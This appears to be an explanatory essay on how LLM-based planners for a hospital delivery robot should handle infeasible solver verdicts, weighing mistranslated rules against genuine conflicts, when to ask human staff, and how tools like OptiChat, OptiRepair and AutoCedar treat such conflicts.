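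The opposite mistake is to "repair" a genuine conflict, such as the two simultaneous emergencies, by inventing the exception to R2 for times when the robot is already out. The decision about which patient waits is then made in the translation, where nobody would think to look for it. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron warned of this problem in automated decisions by government agencies. She argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they put them into code, and that neither the public nor the courts can review the changes.

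The invented exception also affects later orders. If an emergency order comes in half a minute after the robot leaves on a routine delivery, the robot could turn back, collect the drug and reach the ward 4.5 minutes after the order, as R2 requires. The exception lets it finish the routine delivery first. That takes another 3.5 minutes, and the trips back to the pharmacy and out to the ward take four minutes each, so the emergency drug arrives 11.5 minutes after the order.

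### How much a check can settle

A planner can be unsure whether a conflict is genuine even after a good check. For example, take invented rates of 3% for spurious conflicts and 0.5% for genuine ones, ignoring drafting faults. In 10,000 situations, the solver returns 350 infeasible verdicts, of which 300 (about 86%) are spurious.

A reviewer then compares the clashing formulas with their text. Suppose that the reviewer finds the translation faithful in 90% of the genuine cases and, wrongly, in 20% of the spurious ones:

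| Reviewer's finding | Spurious | Genuine | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Unfaithful | 240 | 5 | 245 |
| Total | 300 | 50 | 350 |

The reviewer is right in 285 of the 350 cases (81%). But of the 105 conflicts where the reviewer passed the translation, 60 (57%) are spurious, so a planner that relaxed a norm after every such finding would be wrong most of the time.

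If the checks make their mistakes independently, a second check with the same error rates would reduce the share of spurious conflicts to 23%, and a third would reduce it to 6%. But two language models may make many of the same mistakes. If the second model passes 80% of the mistranslations that the first one missed, the share falls only to 54%. After comparing the rules with the text, it is therefore better to use a different kind of check, such as testing the rules on cases whose correct answers a pharmacist knows.

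The result also depends heavily on the assumed 3%, which may be too high for some tasks. *ASTOR* (2026) tested several ways of turning word problems into optimization models. On problems with strict constraints, every method dropped constraints about twice as often as it made the problem too strict. The paper's own method gave 43 answers better than the true optimum, which suggests a missing constraint, and 17 worse. No method produced more than three formulations that were infeasible or had no finite optimum. But those problems had known solutions, and a rulebook offers more chances for conflict because many norms must hold together as circumstances change.

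If only 0.3% of situations gave a spurious conflict, 38% of infeasible verdicts would be spurious before the check, and 12% would be spurious after the translation was found to be faithful. A hospital can lower its rate of spurious conflicts by repairing wrong formulas, since a single one may cause dozens of these conflicts a year. The check then becomes more informative.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

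Let p be the probability that a conflict is spurious. Relaxing a norm is a mistake if the conflict is spurious, and changing a formula is a mistake if the conflict is genuine. Let these mistakes cost L and H, and let asking a person cost A. The expected costs are:

- relax: p × L
- repair: (1 − p) × H
- ask: A

The values A = 1, L = 20 and H = 50 are also invented. H is the largest because a wrong repair stays in the formalization and affects every later order, while a relaxation can last only as long as the order that needed it. After the reviewer has found the translation faithful, p is 57%. The expected loss is then 11.4 for relaxing and 21.4 for repairing. Both exceed A, so the planner should ask.

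Relaxing is better than asking only if p is below A/L, which is 5%. Three independent checks still leave p at 6%, so asking remains better. Repairing is better than asking only if the chance of a genuine conflict is below A/H, which is 2%. When the reviewer finds the translation unfaithful, that chance is 5 in 245, or just over 2%, so asking is only slightly better than repairing. Finding the missing exception word for word in the rulebook would make the repair much safer.

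Questions become less useful if people answer them without thinking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, which suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of those requests probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But if each of the 350 infeasible verdicts a year led to a question, the hospital's pharmacists would have to answer almost one a day.

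The planner can ask fewer questions by asking once about each suspicious formula instead of once about each order. If R1's missing exception would cause 50 false conflicts, an answer at the first can prevent the other 49. A question that requires some thought, such as "May emergency morphine leave without a second signature?", is also more helpful than "Approve this change?"

### Weighted relaxation

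If a conflict remains after steps 1 to 5, someone has to decide which norm to relax and by how much. Deleting a norm usually relaxes it too much. For example, if the planner deletes R2 because two emergencies happen at once, no formula limits how late the second drug can arrive, so the robot could finish its routine deliveries first.

Weighted relaxation keeps the norm but allows a measured breach. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, describe this method as part of a system that explains optimization models to their users. They prefer it to removing constraints because each constraint usually matters in practice. The method adds a *slack variable* to each limit that people can change, and the solver looks for the plan with the smallest total slack. A designer can multiply each slack variable by a weight that reflects the cost of the change.

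For the two emergencies, let s(o) be the number of minutes by which order o is late. The deadline for each order becomes

arrive(o) ≤ 5 + s(o), with s(o) ≥ 0,

and the solver minimizes w₁s(1) + w₂s(2). Whichever order goes second arrives at minute 12 and is seven minutes late. If order 1 is for a cardiac arrest and has a weight of 3 per minute, making it wait costs 21. If order 2 is for a painful but stable fracture and has a weight of 1, making it wait costs 7. The robot therefore goes to the cardiac arrest first. The hospital made this choice openly when it set the weights.

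Some limits should have no slack. *OptiChat* gives the example of a machine's processing times, which a manager can't simply decide to change. In the hospital, the same is true of travel times and any national law the hospital can't waive.

Weighting the rules can't reveal a mistranslation, however. Suppose that R1 has lost its exception, and that the penalty is 20 for leaving without a required signature and 1 for each minute of delay. For a single emergency order, waiting for the signatory makes the morphine nine minutes late, a penalty of 9, so the robot waits. If the penalty for the missing signature is only 5, the robot leaves at once. That is the right plan, but the log wrongly records a breach of R1.

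The other hospital's written R1 has no exception, but its formulas are the same. The solver's result depends only on the formulas, the facts and the weights, so if both hospitals use the same weights, the solver returns the same plan for both, whatever those weights are. *OptiChat* avoids this problem by starting from a model that an optimization expert wrote.

A designer could use weights to express doubt about a translation instead. Suppose that each formula i has a probability pᵢ of being wrong, independently of the others, and that translation errors explain the whole conflict. Among the sets of formulas whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, the one most likely to contain exactly the wrong formulas has the smallest sum of

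ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

With the earlier error probabilities of 40% for R1, 1% for R2 and 10% for R3, the weights are about 0.4, 4.6 and 2.2. R1 and R3 have a combined weight of 2.6, so together they are more suspect than R2 alone. These weights help a planner choose which formulas to review first, but they are a poor basis for choosing which norm to relax. R1's weight is low because its translation is doubtful, and the second signature may still matter. A planner therefore needs one number for how much a norm matters and another for how likely its formula is to be wrong.

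### What existing systems do with an infeasible verdict

Most existing systems are built on an assumption about who is at fault. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on the assumption that the user's wishes have to change. It used GPT-4, now an old model, to translate travel requests for the solver Z3. When Z3 found no plan, it returned the clashing constraints, and the model looked up more information and suggested a change to the request. In one case there was no flight between two cities, so the model suggested another destination.

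The researchers tested this on 39 impossible requests for international trips and 12 for trips within the United States. Simulated users either accepted every suggestion or refused to change one wish, such as the budget. The system found a feasible plan within ten rounds in 79% of the international tests and 85% of the domestic ones. Allowing 20 rounds raised these rates to 82% and 92%. When the system was not told which constraints clashed, the ten-round rates fell to 64% and 80%.

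The researchers made every request impossible on purpose, so these figures don't measure whether the system can recognize a false conflict. In a separate test of 1,000 requests that did have solutions, the system with GPT-4 returned no plan for 85. Hao and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were false conflicts rather than crashes or timeouts. For each false conflict, the system would have asked the traveler to give up a requirement that could have been met.

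ORPilot, the tool for business problems, assumes the opposite and treats every infeasible verdict as a modeling error. Xie reports that one or two retries fix most failures. The proposed classifier would use the solver's status codes, the structure of the constraints and features that a language model extracts from the text. The two hospitals have identical status codes and constraints, so only the text could help tell them apart.

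Xie also proposes that a second program explain confirmed conflicts to the user in ordinary language, for example that a factory's weekly capacity is too small for the minimum demand in week 3. ORPilot already avoids some mistakes by asking questions before it builds a model, which is much less disruptive than asking during an emergency. In one test, its summary listed storage limits and costs as varying from month to month, and the user corrected this.

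Other tools look for the faulty step in the translation. *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) gives a language model the minimal conflicting set and asks whether the error is in the model's own work or in the earlier extraction of the problem. Neither answer is correct when the rules really conflict, but Sarkar's prompt let the model leave its formulas unchanged if the problem really had no solution.

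*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) adds a test of whether a repair makes practical sense. A language model first changes an infeasible supply-chain model until the solver finds a solution. A program then applies up to five checks from inventory theory, such as whether order sizes swing wildly from one period to the next. These checks can catch repairs that the solver accepts but that would not work in practice. For example, relaxing a capacity limit might allow a site to order ten times as much as it can physically handle.

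On 284 test problems, 22 general-purpose models restored feasibility only 28% of the time on average, and about one in four of their feasible repairs failed the practical checks. Three models did badly on these checks because they didn't follow the required output format, and the failure rate among the other 19 was about 13%. Two small models that the researchers trained for the task restored feasibility in 97% of cases, and about 80% of all their repairs also passed the checks. The general-purpose models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

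Ao and colleagues created each test problem by planting an error in a model that had a solution, so none of the conflicts was genuine. A system that always changed the formulas would never be wrong to do so. The practical checks also can't show what the rules allow. For example, sending emergency morphine without a second signature makes practical sense in both hospitals, but only one hospital's rules allow it.

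AutoCedar comes closest to the procedure above. It first searches for contradictory requirements, then keeps the requirements fixed while the model writes the policy. It instructs the model that "a suspected target conflict must be returned for review, never silently removed." This guards against removing a genuine conflict as if it were a translation error, though a reviewer can still approve a wrong translation.

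### When time runs out

AutoCedar makes up to 20 attempts by default. If none passes, it returns no policy and reports how many checks still fail. Returning no policy is safe for access control because Cedar denies any request that no rule allows. But a hospital robot that does nothing breaks R2 and leaves a patient in pain.

The robot must leave by minute 1 to deliver the morphine on time. In Hao and colleagues' travel tests, the solver took 38 seconds on average for the requests it solved. A planner with a similar delay would have about 20 seconds left to find the clashing rules and ask someone. The pharmacist at the counter might answer in time, but the people who wrote the rules wouldn't.

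The hospital should therefore decide in advance whom the robot alerts and what it does if nobody answers. For example, it could let emergency drugs leave with one pharmacist's approval and have the second signatory check the record afterwards. Such a default is itself a norm, so the people with authority over R1 have to approve it and write it into the rulebook. Without a default, the robot should stay where it is and sound an alarm so that staff can take over.

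The alert should include the clashing sentences, the plan the robot would otherwise follow, and any unfinished checks. If the person on duty allows a breach, the permission should apply only to that order, and the formulas should stay as they are. The log should list the conflict as unresolved, not as genuine, so that someone finishes the review after the delivery. Otherwise a missing exception in R1 could also hold up the next emergency order.
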